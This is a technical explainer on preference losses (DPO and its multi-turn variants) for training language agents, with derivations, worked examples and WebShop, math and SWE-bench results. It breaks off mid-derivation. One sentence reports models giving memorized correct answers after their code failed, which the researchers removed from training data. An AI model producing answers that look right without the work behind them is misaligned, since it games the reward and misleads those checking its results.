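# Preference losses for language agents that act over many turns

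## What is a preference loss, and what changes when a model acts over many turns?

A preference loss is an objective for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two outputs, one of which a person or an automatic scorer has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Developers usually apply such a loss late in training, to a model that already writes fluently and has been trained to imitate good answers. Preference losses are popular partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived for one prompt and one response.

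A language agent, by contrast, is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result, for example when it shops on a website, runs code, calls tools or talks to someone. Each episode produces a record in which the model's outputs alternate with replies it did not write. Researchers have trained agents on pairs of these records with only small changes to DPO, but it is not obvious that the derivation of DPO still holds for such records.

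### The agent as a decision process

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) prints the records of two agents that were both told to buy a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than 40 dollars in a simulated online shop. Both agents searched for the same words and opened the same product. The first then wrote that the listing was already a three-piece set and bought it. It finished in three turns and earned a reward of 0.5 because it hadn't selected the colour option. The second clicked the "3pcs" option before buying, took four turns and earned 1.0.

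A turn is one action of the agent, written aₜ, and consists of everything the model outputs before the shop replies, including any reasoning before the command. The state sₜ is the full history up to that action, which includes the instruction and all earlier actions and replies. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, set up the agent this way for shopping, science and household tasks. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, do the same for a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Song and colleagues use "state" only for the hidden condition of the environment, which the agent sees only through observations. Treating the history as the state turns that partially observable problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard formal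 model of acting in steps.

Because the state includes the history, it grows with every turn. An agent that clicks back to the search page sees an old page but is in a new state. In the shopping example, the two agents are in the same state before their first and second turns, because they wrote the same first thought and the same query. Their states differ from the third turn on. Both had opened the same product, but they wrote different reasoning before opening it, and that reasoning is part of the history.

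A trajectory τ is the complete record of an episode. It contains the instruction, then alternating actions and replies over T turns, numbered t = 0 to T − 1. The policy π is the model, and π(a|s) is the probability that it writes action a in state s. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the action's tokens (word fragments).

Rewards r(s, a) may arrive at any turn, though in the shop only the purchase earns one. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that the agent aims at the largest expected value of

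r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.0 on the fourth turn is worth about 0.73 at the start. Song and colleagues use no discount and score a trajectory by its final reward alone.

Training an agent usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect trajectories from an expert, which may be a person, a hand-written solver or a stronger model, and train the policy to make the expert's actions more probable by minimising −Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ). Imitation alone is not enough, because the expert's trajectories do not include failures to avoid. They also leave out the unfamiliar states that an agent reaches through its own early mistakes, where it tends to make more mistakes, a problem known as compounding errors.

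The loss in this first stage counts only the tokens of the agent's actions, and this restriction carries over to everything after it. The model reads a trajectory as one long sequence of tokens, which also includes the task description and the environment's replies. Song and colleagues therefore multiply each token's log-probability by an indicator, which is one for action tokens and zero for the rest. In the shopping record, the agent's reasoning and its command to click "3pcs" count, but the shop's confirmation of the click does not. The model still reads the masked tokens as context, so they affect the loss indirectly, through the probabilities of the next action. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to predict the text of product pages, which is not part of the agent's job.

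### Deriving DPO for a single response

The derivation of DPO concerns one state s and one action a, which for a chatbot are the prompt and the response. Suppose that a reward r(s, a) measures how good the action is. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that earlier work on learning from human feedback had used, with actions drawn from π:

maximise over π:  E r(s, a) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

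The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. Write ρ(s, a) for the log-ratio:

ρ(s, a) = log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

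The KL divergence is the average of ρ over actions drawn from π, and β sets how heavily each unit of it is penalised. The penalty is there because a reward estimated from data is reliable only near the outputs it was fitted on, and because a policy that maximises reward without the penalty may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution. Since the penalty is itself an average of log-ratios, the whole objective is the average of r(s, a) − βρ(s, a). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of the average of

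log π(a|s) − log( π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) )

That would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in the second logarithm, if only the expression were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values over all actions need not sum to one. Dividing it by their sum repairs this:

Z(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β)

Z(s) is the partition function. It depends on the state, the reference policy and the reward, but not on π, so the division shifts the objective by an amount that no choice of π can alter. What remains is a true KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

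π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

The optimal policy multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the action's reward. The larger β is, the more slowly this factor grows and the closer the optimal policy stays to the reference.

As a recipe the formula is of little use, because Z(s) is a sum over every text that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

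r(s, a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s)

The second ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical assumption about comparisons. If a⁺ and a⁻ are two actions in the same state, then the chance that a judge prefers a⁺ is

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ( r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻) ),  where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Only the difference of the two rewards matters. Each reward contains the term β log Z(s), and it is the same term in both, since both actions answer the same state. The subtraction removes it. Putting the policy under training in the place of the unknown optimum, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed preference, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

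L = −log σ( β ρ(s, a⁺) − β ρ(s, a⁻) )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. It needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two texts in each pair, so it doesn't require a separate reward model, a partition function or fresh samples from the policy.

For a single response, removing Z(s) loses no useful information. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so β log Z(s) affects neither.

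A small invented example shows the cancellation. Suppose an agent on the product page has only three possible actions, the reward for each action is the score it eventually leads to, and β = 0.5.

| Action | Reference probability | Reward r | Reference × exp(r/β) | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "3pcs" | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.428 |
| Buy now | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.072 |
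| Back to search | 0.30 | 0.0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −0.572 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, so β log Z is 0.572. Adding 0.572 to each entry of the last column recovers the rewards 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Comparing "click 3pcs" with "buy now" doesn't require Z, because the scaled log-ratios differ by 0.428 − (−0.072) = 0.5, which is already the difference between the rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference gives a 62% chance of preferring the click. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.693. At the optimal policy, the loss on a pair in which the click won is 0.474.

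A training step raises the log-probability of a⁺ and lowers that of a⁻. It scales both changes by β and by the probability that the current policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this probability weighting can cause the language model to degenerate.

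### From one response to a whole trajectory

An agent developer could keep this loss unchanged by comparing two possible next actions from the same state. But someone would then have to judge individual actions, and most agent environments only score the whole episode. Xiong and colleagues therefore apply the Bradley-Terry model to whole trajectories. They assume each trajectory has a utility, for instance 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise. They then model the probability of preferring one trajectory over another from the same prompt as a function of the difference in their utilities.

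In ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization), the method of Song and colleagues, the fine-tuned agent attempts each training task once, and the environment scores the attempt. If the score differs from that of the expert's trajectory for the same task, the better trajectory becomes τ⁺ and the worse τ⁻. If both succeed, the developers discard the pair. They then train the agent on the remaining pairs, using its version from before this round as the reference policy, and may repeat the cycle with new attempts. The labels arguably don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, which treats preferences as probabilistic, because comparing the same two scores always gives the same result. ETO uses Bradley-Terry more as a convenient way to obtain a loss than as a description of a judge.

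The loss itself follows from the way in which a trajectory's probability factorises. Song and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its logarithm is a sum over turns, and so is the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference. Trajectory-level DPO, for one pair, is then

L = −log σ( β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

where the first sum runs over the T⁺ turns of the preferred trajectory and the second over the T⁻ turns of the rejected one. The mask from supervised fine-tuning applies again, and here it has a stronger justification. The true probability of a trajectory also includes the probabilities of the environment's replies, but the environment behaves in the same way whichever policy is acting, so these factors are equal in the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and drop out. Leaving the environment's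 tokens unmasked would put something else in their place, namely the two language models' guesses about what the shop was going to display.

If the two shopping records had formed a training pair, the log-ratios might have been 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 over the four turns of the better purchase, and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.6 over the three turns of the worse one. The sums are 1.5 and −0.5. With β = 0.1, the value Song and colleagues chose for this shop, the scaled difference is 0.2, the predicted chance of the right preference is 55% and the loss is 0.598. The opening search is the same action in the same state on both sides, so its 0.2 cancels and the loss doesn't push its probability up or down. The loss pushes up the probabilities of the other actions in the better trajectory and pushes down those in the worse one, with the same weight for every turn in the pair.

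Most of the experiments with this loss and its rivals use four benchmarks:

- WebShop is the shop of the example, which Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions; the purchase earns between 0 and 1 according to how well its type, attributes, options and price match the request.
- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, is a text simulation with 30 elementary-school science tasks, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity, and it scores from 0 to 1 with partial credit for subgoals.
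- ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, turns six types of household chore into text games, with separate tests in rooms absent from training; Song and colleagues count only success or failure.
- SOTOPIA, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, has two agents play characters with private social goals for at most 20 turns and scores them on seven dimensions, of which Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, mainly use goal completion and the effect on the relationship.

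Researchers still use these older environments. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### Two doubts about the summed loss

Song and colleagues apply the DPO derivation to agents by treating the whole trajectory as a single response to the task. The partition function then sums over all possible trajectories, so it depends only on the task and cancels as before. Shi and colleagues object that DPO's derivation suits a single choice, whereas an agent chooses an action in each state it reaches. Applying the KL penalty at every state and using DPO's method to rewrite the reward turn by turn gives each turn its own β log Z(sₜ) term.

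In the shopping pair, this leaves four such terms for the better trajectory and three for the worse one. The first two on each side match because the agents were still in the same states. The better trajectory also has β log Z(s₂⁺) and β log Z(s₃⁺), the worse one has β log Z(s₂⁻), and nothing in the derivation makes the sum of the first two equal the third. The argument that Z(s) carries no useful information fails here too, because if we added an amount that depends only on the state to each turn's reward, the totals of two trajectories would shift by different amounts once their states differ, and this could reverse which one is better.

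Unequal length is a separate problem that would remain even if the partition function had the same value in every state. If one trajectory has four turns and the other has three, subtracting their sums leaves one β log Z term. The longer trajectory also contributes more log-ratios, so its total may be large, positive or negative, simply because it has more turns. Expert trajectories in the data of Song and colleagues average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld, and the last figure excludes two ScienceWorld tasks that they dropped because the solutions were too long. A failed attempt may end much earlier than the expert's or continue until it reaches the step limit. Ma and colleagues conclude that ETO's extension of DPO lacks a rigorous proof, although they accept the same summed loss when both trajectories have the same number of turns.

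## Does the partition function cancel over several turns?

The partition function cancels if the environment's replies are deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same reply. Xiong and colleagues derived this result for agents that call a code interpreter. They kept a KL penalty at every state, as the objection to the summed loss requires, and still arrived at the loss that ETO uses, which they call M-DPO (multi-turn DPO). When replies are random, an extra term appears, and the same loss can train an agent to choose the worse action.

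### Solving the turns backwards

The objective is the one behind single-response DPO, with one penalty per turn:

maximise over π:  E [ u(τ) − β Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) ) ]

Here u(τ) is the utility of the whole trajectory, and there is no discount.

It is easiest to start with the last turn, when the agent has only one action left to choose and its earlier actions are fixed. This is the single-response problem with u as the reward, so the known solution applies. At this optimum, the reward minus the penalty equals β log Z for every action, so β log Z is also the best score the agent can expect from that state. This quantity is the soft value, V.

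One turn earlier, the agent chooses an action that earns nothing itself but leads, through the environment's reply, to a last state with a known soft value. Averaging that value over the possible replies gives a number Q(s, a), which tells how good the action is once the future has been counted. The agent again faces a single choice, now with Q in the place of the reward, and the same solution applies again. Repeating the step back to the first turn gives three rules:

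Q(sₜ, aₜ) = u(τ) at the last turn, and E[ V(sₜ₊₁) ] at every earlier turn

V(sₜ) = β log Z(sₜ),  where Z(sₜ) = Σₐ π_ref(a|sₜ) exp( Q(sₜ, a)/β )

π*(a|sₜ) = π_ref(a|sₜ) exp( Q(sₜ, a)/β ) / Z(sₜ)

The word "soft" refers to how V combines the Q values of the actions. V approaches the Q of the best action when β is very small and the average Q under the reference policy when β is very large.

Every turn therefore has its own partition function, as Shi and colleagues say. But the cancellation depends on each Z(sₜ) already including everything that may happen later, which it does because the exponent contains Q rather than the immediate reward.

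### What is left after adding up the turns

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives, for every turn,

β ρ(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

The soft value of the second state enters this equation twice, once inside Q at the first turn with a plus sign, and once at the second turn with a minus sign. The same happens at each later state. When Xiong and colleagues add up all the turns and solve for the utility, they get

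u(τ) = β Σₜ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s₀) + C

C = Σₜ [ V(sₜ₊₁) − E V(sₜ₊₁) ]

where the sum in C runs over every turn except the last, and E averages over the replies that could have followed sₜ and aₜ.

The summed log-ratios are what the loss can compute. V(s₀) is the value of the first state, and since both trajectories in a pair start from the same task, it disappears when one utility is subtracted from the other. C measures luck: how much better or worse the actual replies turned out than the average reply would have. If only one reply is possible, the state that follows is exactly the expected one and C is zero. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

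L = −log σ( β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) )

This is trajectory-level DPO, term for term. (Xiong and colleagues print the loss with the two trajectories in the opposite order, which would lower the probability of the preferred one if anyone took it literally. Their own expression for the utility gives the order shown here.)

The sum doesn't require the two trajectories to have the same number of turns. Xiong and colleagues assume a fixed number to simplify the analysis, but they point out that an agent that answers early can be treated as staying in an absorbing state, where nothing more happens. The agent has no choices to make in those remaining turns, so their log-ratios are zero. An extra turn adds one more partition function, but the Q of the previous turn contains the same quantity with the opposite sign.

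In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had already obtained the same telescoping sum for the tokens of a chatbot's response. In their version, each token is an action and the next state is the old text with that token attached, so the transitions are deterministic. They allow a reward at every token and, from the start, let the two responses differ in length. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this work and two other papers with similar mathematics. Their contribution is to include messages that the model did not write, which introduces the term C.

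The token-level paper also settles the worry that an amount added in each state could reverse which of two trajectories is better. Rafailov and colleagues use a classical result about which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged: the new reward must equal r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, all values of Φ cancel except those at the two ends. With deterministic replies the scaled log-ratio has exactly this form,

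β ρ(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

so a turn's log-ratio is its reward plus the change in the agent's prospects. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has a representation of this kind, which means that the loss does not restrict what the agent can learn to value.

The theorem needs both trajectories to start in the same state and run to a terminal state, where no future value remains. The first condition is easy to arrange, but a developer can violate the second by accident. If long trajectories are cut to fit into memory, the soft value of the last state before the cut stays in the sum, and it will usually differ between the two trajectories. With a discount factor, the sum still telescopes if the objective discounts the penalties along with the rewards, but each log-ratio is then weighted by γᵗ.

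### A pair of unequal length

Suppose an agent can choose "stop", which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or "go", which leads to a second choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose uniformly in both states.

After "go", the partition function is ½e¹ + ½e⁰ = 1.859, and its logarithm, 0.620, is the soft value of that state. At the start, "go" is therefore worth 0.620 and "stop" is worth 0. The partition function there is ½e^0.620 + ½e⁰ = 1.430, so the soft value of the first state is 0.357. The optimal policy chooses "go" with probability 0.650 and then takes the option worth 1 with probability 0.731. Dividing each probability by the reference probability of 0.5 and taking the logarithm gives the log-ratios.

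| Trajectory | Reward | Log-ratio, first turn | Log-ratio, second turn | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, then the option worth 1 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
| Go, then the option worth 0 | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| Stop | 0 | −0.357 | none | −0.357 |

The sums for "go, then 1" and "stop" differ by exactly 1, which is the difference in reward, although one trajectory has two turns and the other has one. The two trajectories with reward 0 have the same sum despite their different lengths. Adding 0.357, the soft value of the first state, to every sum recovers the rewards. The soft value of the middle state, 0.620, cancels because in "go, then 1" the first turn contributes 0.620 − 0.357 and the second contributes 1 − 0.620.

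"Go" has no reward of its own, but its log-ratio is positive because it leads somewhere valuable. In principle, a loss computed only on whole trajectories can therefore still assign credit to the right turn. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to 250,000 dollars and the position to a management one, and computed the log-ratio of each token. The log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The paper shows only a few such examples, all of them single responses without tool output, so they are encouraging but don't measure how reliable the effect is.

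The example also shows where the claim that Z(s) cannot cancel comes from. To motivate DMPO, Shi and colleagues take the solution for a single choice, with the immediate reward in the exponent, and apply it at every turn. In the example, neither "go" nor "stop" earns an immediate reward, so this formula keeps both at probability 0.5. The log-ratios of "go, then 1" add up to only 0.380, and the missing 0.620 is the log Z of the second state, which does not cancel. The resulting policy is not optimal. It scores 0.310 on the multi-turn objective, while the policy from the backward recursion scores 0.357. The leftover partition function comes from ignoring future rewards at the first turn. It does not arise in the problem Shi and colleagues set out to solve, at least with deterministic replies. The similar objection about unequal lengths that Kong, Ma and colleagues raise in *SDPO* applies to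 DMPO's own derivation, which penalises something other than the policy at each turn.

Song and colleagues' shortcut for ETO, which treats the whole trajectory as one response, is also exact here. The reference policy produces the three trajectories with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its trajectory's reward and adding the products gives 1.430 again. Dividing each product by this sum gives the same probabilities as the two-step calculation. The objection that ETO's derivation skipped an argument is correct, but for deterministic environments the argument exists and the loss doesn't need to change.

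### Random replies

Now suppose action a gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, while action b always gives 0. Action a loses 5 on average, so with β = 1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy chooses it less than 1% of the time.

A developer collects pairs in which one trajectory took a and the other took b. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 5 beats 0 in 99.3% of comparisons and a loss of 20 practically never does, so a wins about 60% of all comparisons. The summed loss has only one free quantity to fit to these data, the difference between the scaled log-ratios of a and b. The loss is lowest when the sigmoid of that difference equals a's win rate, which happens at a difference of 0.389. The trained policy then chooses a about 60% of the time and loses 2.98 on average, compared with 2.50 for the untrained reference. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the policy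 chooses a 98% of the time and loses 4.90.

More data would not fix this. The comparisons record which trajectory did better but not by how much, so six small gains count for more than four large losses. C is 10 for a trajectory in which a led to a gain and −15 for one in which it led to a loss. These values average to zero, but they don't cancel in the loss because the sigmoid is nonlinear. A loss that fits differences in reward by least squares, as REFUEL does, can average them out. Treating the trajectory as one response fails even more visibly. Under that formula, the agent would choose a and receive the gain in about 99% of episodes, as if it could choose the environment's reply as well as its own action.

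How much error C causes depends on the environment. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the soft value from one turn to the next. These are variances of the value, not of the text, so a customer who might write either "thanks" or "thank you" adds no error if the conversation goes equally well from there, while one who might lose patience and leave does add error.

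The condition is plausible in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. The interpreter reruns all the code of the episode in order and returns the output or error message of the latest piece, so the history determines the reply unless a program draws random numbers or reads the clock. They say that the loss is biased for conversations with a person or another language model, so the guarantee doesn't cover social dialogues such as those in SOTOPIA. They also say that the loss doesn't carry over directly to agents in more complex random environments or against opponents who adapt.

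They also outline a remedy. Developers would train a second network to estimate the soft value, using the backward recursion, and then estimate C for each trajectory by sampling replies. The estimate enters the loss as a margin:

L = −log σ( β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) − β Σₜ ρ(sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) + C⁺ − C⁻ )

In the example, the pairs in which a won and those in which it lost now imply the same log-ratio difference. If a brought a reward of 5, the difference plus 10 must equal 5. If a brought −20, the difference minus 15 must equal −20. Both give −5, the true difference in average reward. But the method loses most of what made DPO attractive, because it again needs an additional model and sampled replies. Xiong and colleagues concede that the line between this and ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less clear, and they leave the algorithm to future work.

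### M-DPO with a code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues tested the loss on two collections of mathematics problems. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, and the MATH test set has 5,000 harder problems from fields such as algebra, geometry and number theory. The model had up to six turns to reason, write Python code and read the result.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on up to 510,000 worked solutions written by a larger model. They then ran three iterations of preference training, each with a fresh third of 60,000 training problems. In every iteration, the models generated 30 attempts per problem, and the researchers paired a random correct attempt with a random wrong one, which gave them 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. A model sometimes gave a memorized correct answer right after its code had failed, so the researchers removed such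 attempts from the correct ones.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first on GSM8K and then on MATH. RAFT is a simpler method that only imitates the correct attempts.

| Model | Fine-tuned only | RAFT | Single-turn DPO | M-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
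| Mistral-7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beat these alternatives in all eight comparisons. M-KTO, a related loss for unpaired trajectories, did about as well. In their published abstract, Xiong and colleagues highlight the first row, where M-DPO raised the fine-tuned model's scores by 6.4 points on GSM8K and 5.1 on MATH.

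M-DPO scores 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than single-turn DPO. Both methods compare whole trajectories over three iterations, and they differ only in that M-DPO masks the tokens that the interpreter wrote, while single-turn DPO counts them. The gap therefore measures the harm from training a model on text it will never have to produce, and doesn't test the multi-turn derivation as a whole. Xiong and colleagues mention badly written programs that return long, strange messages as a likely cause of the harm. ETO already masked such tokens, so this result supports its practice too. With 1,319 problems, each GSM8K score has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the smallest gap is weak evidence by itself, but all the gaps have the same sign.

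The choice of reference policy mattered more. In the main experiments, the reference was the model from the previous iteration. When Xiong and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, Gemma-1.1-7B reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH. The main version had already reached 81.5% and 49.1% after one iteration, when both versions still had the same reference. This is slightly awkward for the theory, because the summed loss is derived for a problem that penalizes moving away from one fixed model. The best results came from updating that model at each iteration, which in effect pursues the reward without a lasting penalty. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this works in mathematics because checking the final answer gives a more accurate reward than scoring ordinary chat does.

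Some penalty within each iteration still helped. The same model scored the 83.9% and 51.2% shown in the table with β = 0.1, compared with 81.7% and 50.1% with β = 0.01, and 82.8% and 49.7% with β = 0.5. The weakest penalty (β = 0.01) produced the largest gain in the first iteration, but Xiong and colleagues found that it also made the model's attempts more alike, so later rounds had less to learn from. More varied data also helped. They normally took 20 of the 30 attempts from the current model and 10 from the previous one. Taking all 30 from the current model lowered the final scores to 83.1% and 49.5%.

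A preference loss needs only the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected trajectories to grow, so it can succeed even when the preferred trajectories become less probable. Xiong and colleagues added an imitation term to make the preferred trajectories more probable. It did, but the scores of Gemma-1.1-7B fell to 81.7% and 49.5%. The term helped only when the starting model had barely been fine-tuned. The token-level paper offers an explanation for why the probability of good answers can fall. The log-ratio, averaged over the reference policy's own outputs, is a negative KL divergence, which can only go down as the policy moves away from the reference. In the go-or-stop example it goes from 0 to −0.107. A reference fine-tuned on the preferred answers produces mostly answers like those, so their average probability has to drop.

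Xiong and colleagues also let each model try a problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. M-DPO helped when the models had few attempts, but beyond 16 attempts the trained models did only about as well as the fine-tuned models they started from. This suggests that preference training makes the model produce its good solutions more often but doesn't teach it to solve new problems.

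### An entropy term for coding agents

That limit is a problem for developers who run an agent many times and then choose the best result, because extra runs are wasted if they all resemble each other. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, extend M-DPO with this use in mind. Their method, EntroPO, adds a reward for entropy to the objective, with weight λ. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different actions. The recursion goes through as before, and each turn's contribution to the loss changes from βρ(s, a) to

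β ρ(s, a) + λ log π(a|s)

Setting λ = 0 recovers M-DPO. The proof contains the same term C, which Yu and colleagues set to zero because they assume that running code is deterministic. This seems reasonable for most repositories, though a test that passes only some of the time would violate the assumption.

If two solutions are both correct and the reference policy writes one of them nine times as often as the other, the optimal M-DPO policy keeps that 9 to 1 ratio, because both solutions receive the same reward. The EntroPO optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + λ). With the values that Yu and colleagues used, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the ratio becomes about 7.4 to 1, which is a mild correction. If M-DPO training narrows the range of correct solutions in practice, the cause must be the limited data or the optimisation, because the M-DPO optimum favours the common solution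 no more than the reference did.

Yu and colleagues evaluated the method on SWE-bench, where an agent receives a real issue report from a software project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues that people have checked for clarity, and SWE-bench Lite has 300. They first fine-tuned each model on successful trajectories from a stronger one. They then sampled attempts from both models on separate training problems, preferred those that passed the tests, and trained for one round. The figures below are percentages of Verified issues resolved, averaged over three runs.

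| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | EntroPO | EntroPO, best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 57.5 |

On Lite, the same training raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 33.9% after fine-tuning to 43.7%, and to 48.2% with 16 attempts. A variant that learns from unpaired trajectories did slightly better, and its best single runs with 16 attempts resolved 60.4% of Verified and 49.7% of Lite. Yu and colleagues attribute the small gain for GLM-4.5-Air to the compressed form of training they had to use for a model of that size.

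These figures show that preference training helps coding agents, but they don't isolate the effect of the entropy term, because the baseline is the fine-tuned model, not M-DPO. Yu and colleagues plot the direct comparison for Qwen3-Coder-30B. EntroPO is ahead of M-DPO with a single attempt, and its lead widens as the number of attempts rises to 16. Raising the sampling temperature also makes outputs more varied, but it did not have the same effect in a test with the unpaired version of the multi-turn loss, and performance declined at temperatures above 0.9.

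They also compared a language model's internal representations of ten attempts at each issue to check whether the attempts had become more varied. The average similarity was 0.864 for EntroPO and 0.913 for M-DPO, where 1 would mean identical representations. EntroPO's attempts were more varied by this measure, as expected, but the measure cannot distinguish varied good solutions from varied mistakes.

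Some of the gain from 16 attempts comes from how Yu and colleagues select the winner. They discard attempts that did not finish, that fail regression tests, or that a trained verifier scores as almost certainly wrong. On Verified they then choose the remaining attempt with the most steps, and on Lite the one with the fewest. They explain the difference by saying that issue descriptions in Lite are vaguer, so a long attempt may mean that the agent has gone wrong. For the unpaired variant on Lite, choosing the shortest attempt gave 49.2%, the longest 47.3% and a random one 47.1%, so about two points there depend on a rule that users would have to guess for a new set of issues.

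## How does DMPO remove the partition function?

DMPO removes the partition function by changing the KL penalty. Its penalty compares how often the agent's policy and the reference policy visit each combination of state and action, whereas M-DPO's penalty compares the two policies at every turn. The solution then contains one partition function for the whole problem instead of one per state. Shi and colleagues also rescale each trajectory's score so that this constant cancels when the two trajectories have different lengths. The result is trajectory-level DPO with weights that shrink from one turn to the next.

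The derivation has a gap because it starts from a solution that no agent can reach. The loss is still sound when replies are deterministic and both trajectories have the same number of turns. If the trajectories differ in length, its soundness depends on an extra assumption about how preferences arise.

### Penalising visits instead of choices

The discounted occupancy measure of a policy π is

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

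The occupancy measure gives the probability of getting action a in state s if we run one episode and draw one of its T turns at random, with chances in proportion to 1, γ, γ² and so on. The fraction in front makes these probabilities sum to one, since 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ equals (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

In the go-or-stop example, "stop" earns 0, "go" leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy chooses uniformly. We can give every episode two turns by having an agent that stops wait for one turn with nothing to choose. With γ = 0.9, the first turn has a weight of 1/1.9 = 0.526 and the second 0.474. The reference policy chooses "go" in half of all episodes, so that state-action pair has an occupancy of 0.263. It chooses the reward of 1 in a quarter of all episodes, so that pair has an occupancy of 0.118.

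Shi and colleagues put the penalty on this quantity:

maximise over π:  E r(s, a) − β KL( d_π ‖ d_ref ),  with (s, a) drawn from d_π

The first term is still the expected discounted return, multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵀ), so only the penalty is new. The idea comes from imitation learning, where researchers match an expert's visits to try to limit compounding errors.

The algebra that solved the single-response problem seems to apply again, with a state-action pair in the place of the action:

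d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) exp( r(s, a)/β ) / Z

Z = Σ d_ref(s, a) exp( r(s, a)/β ),  summed over all states and actions

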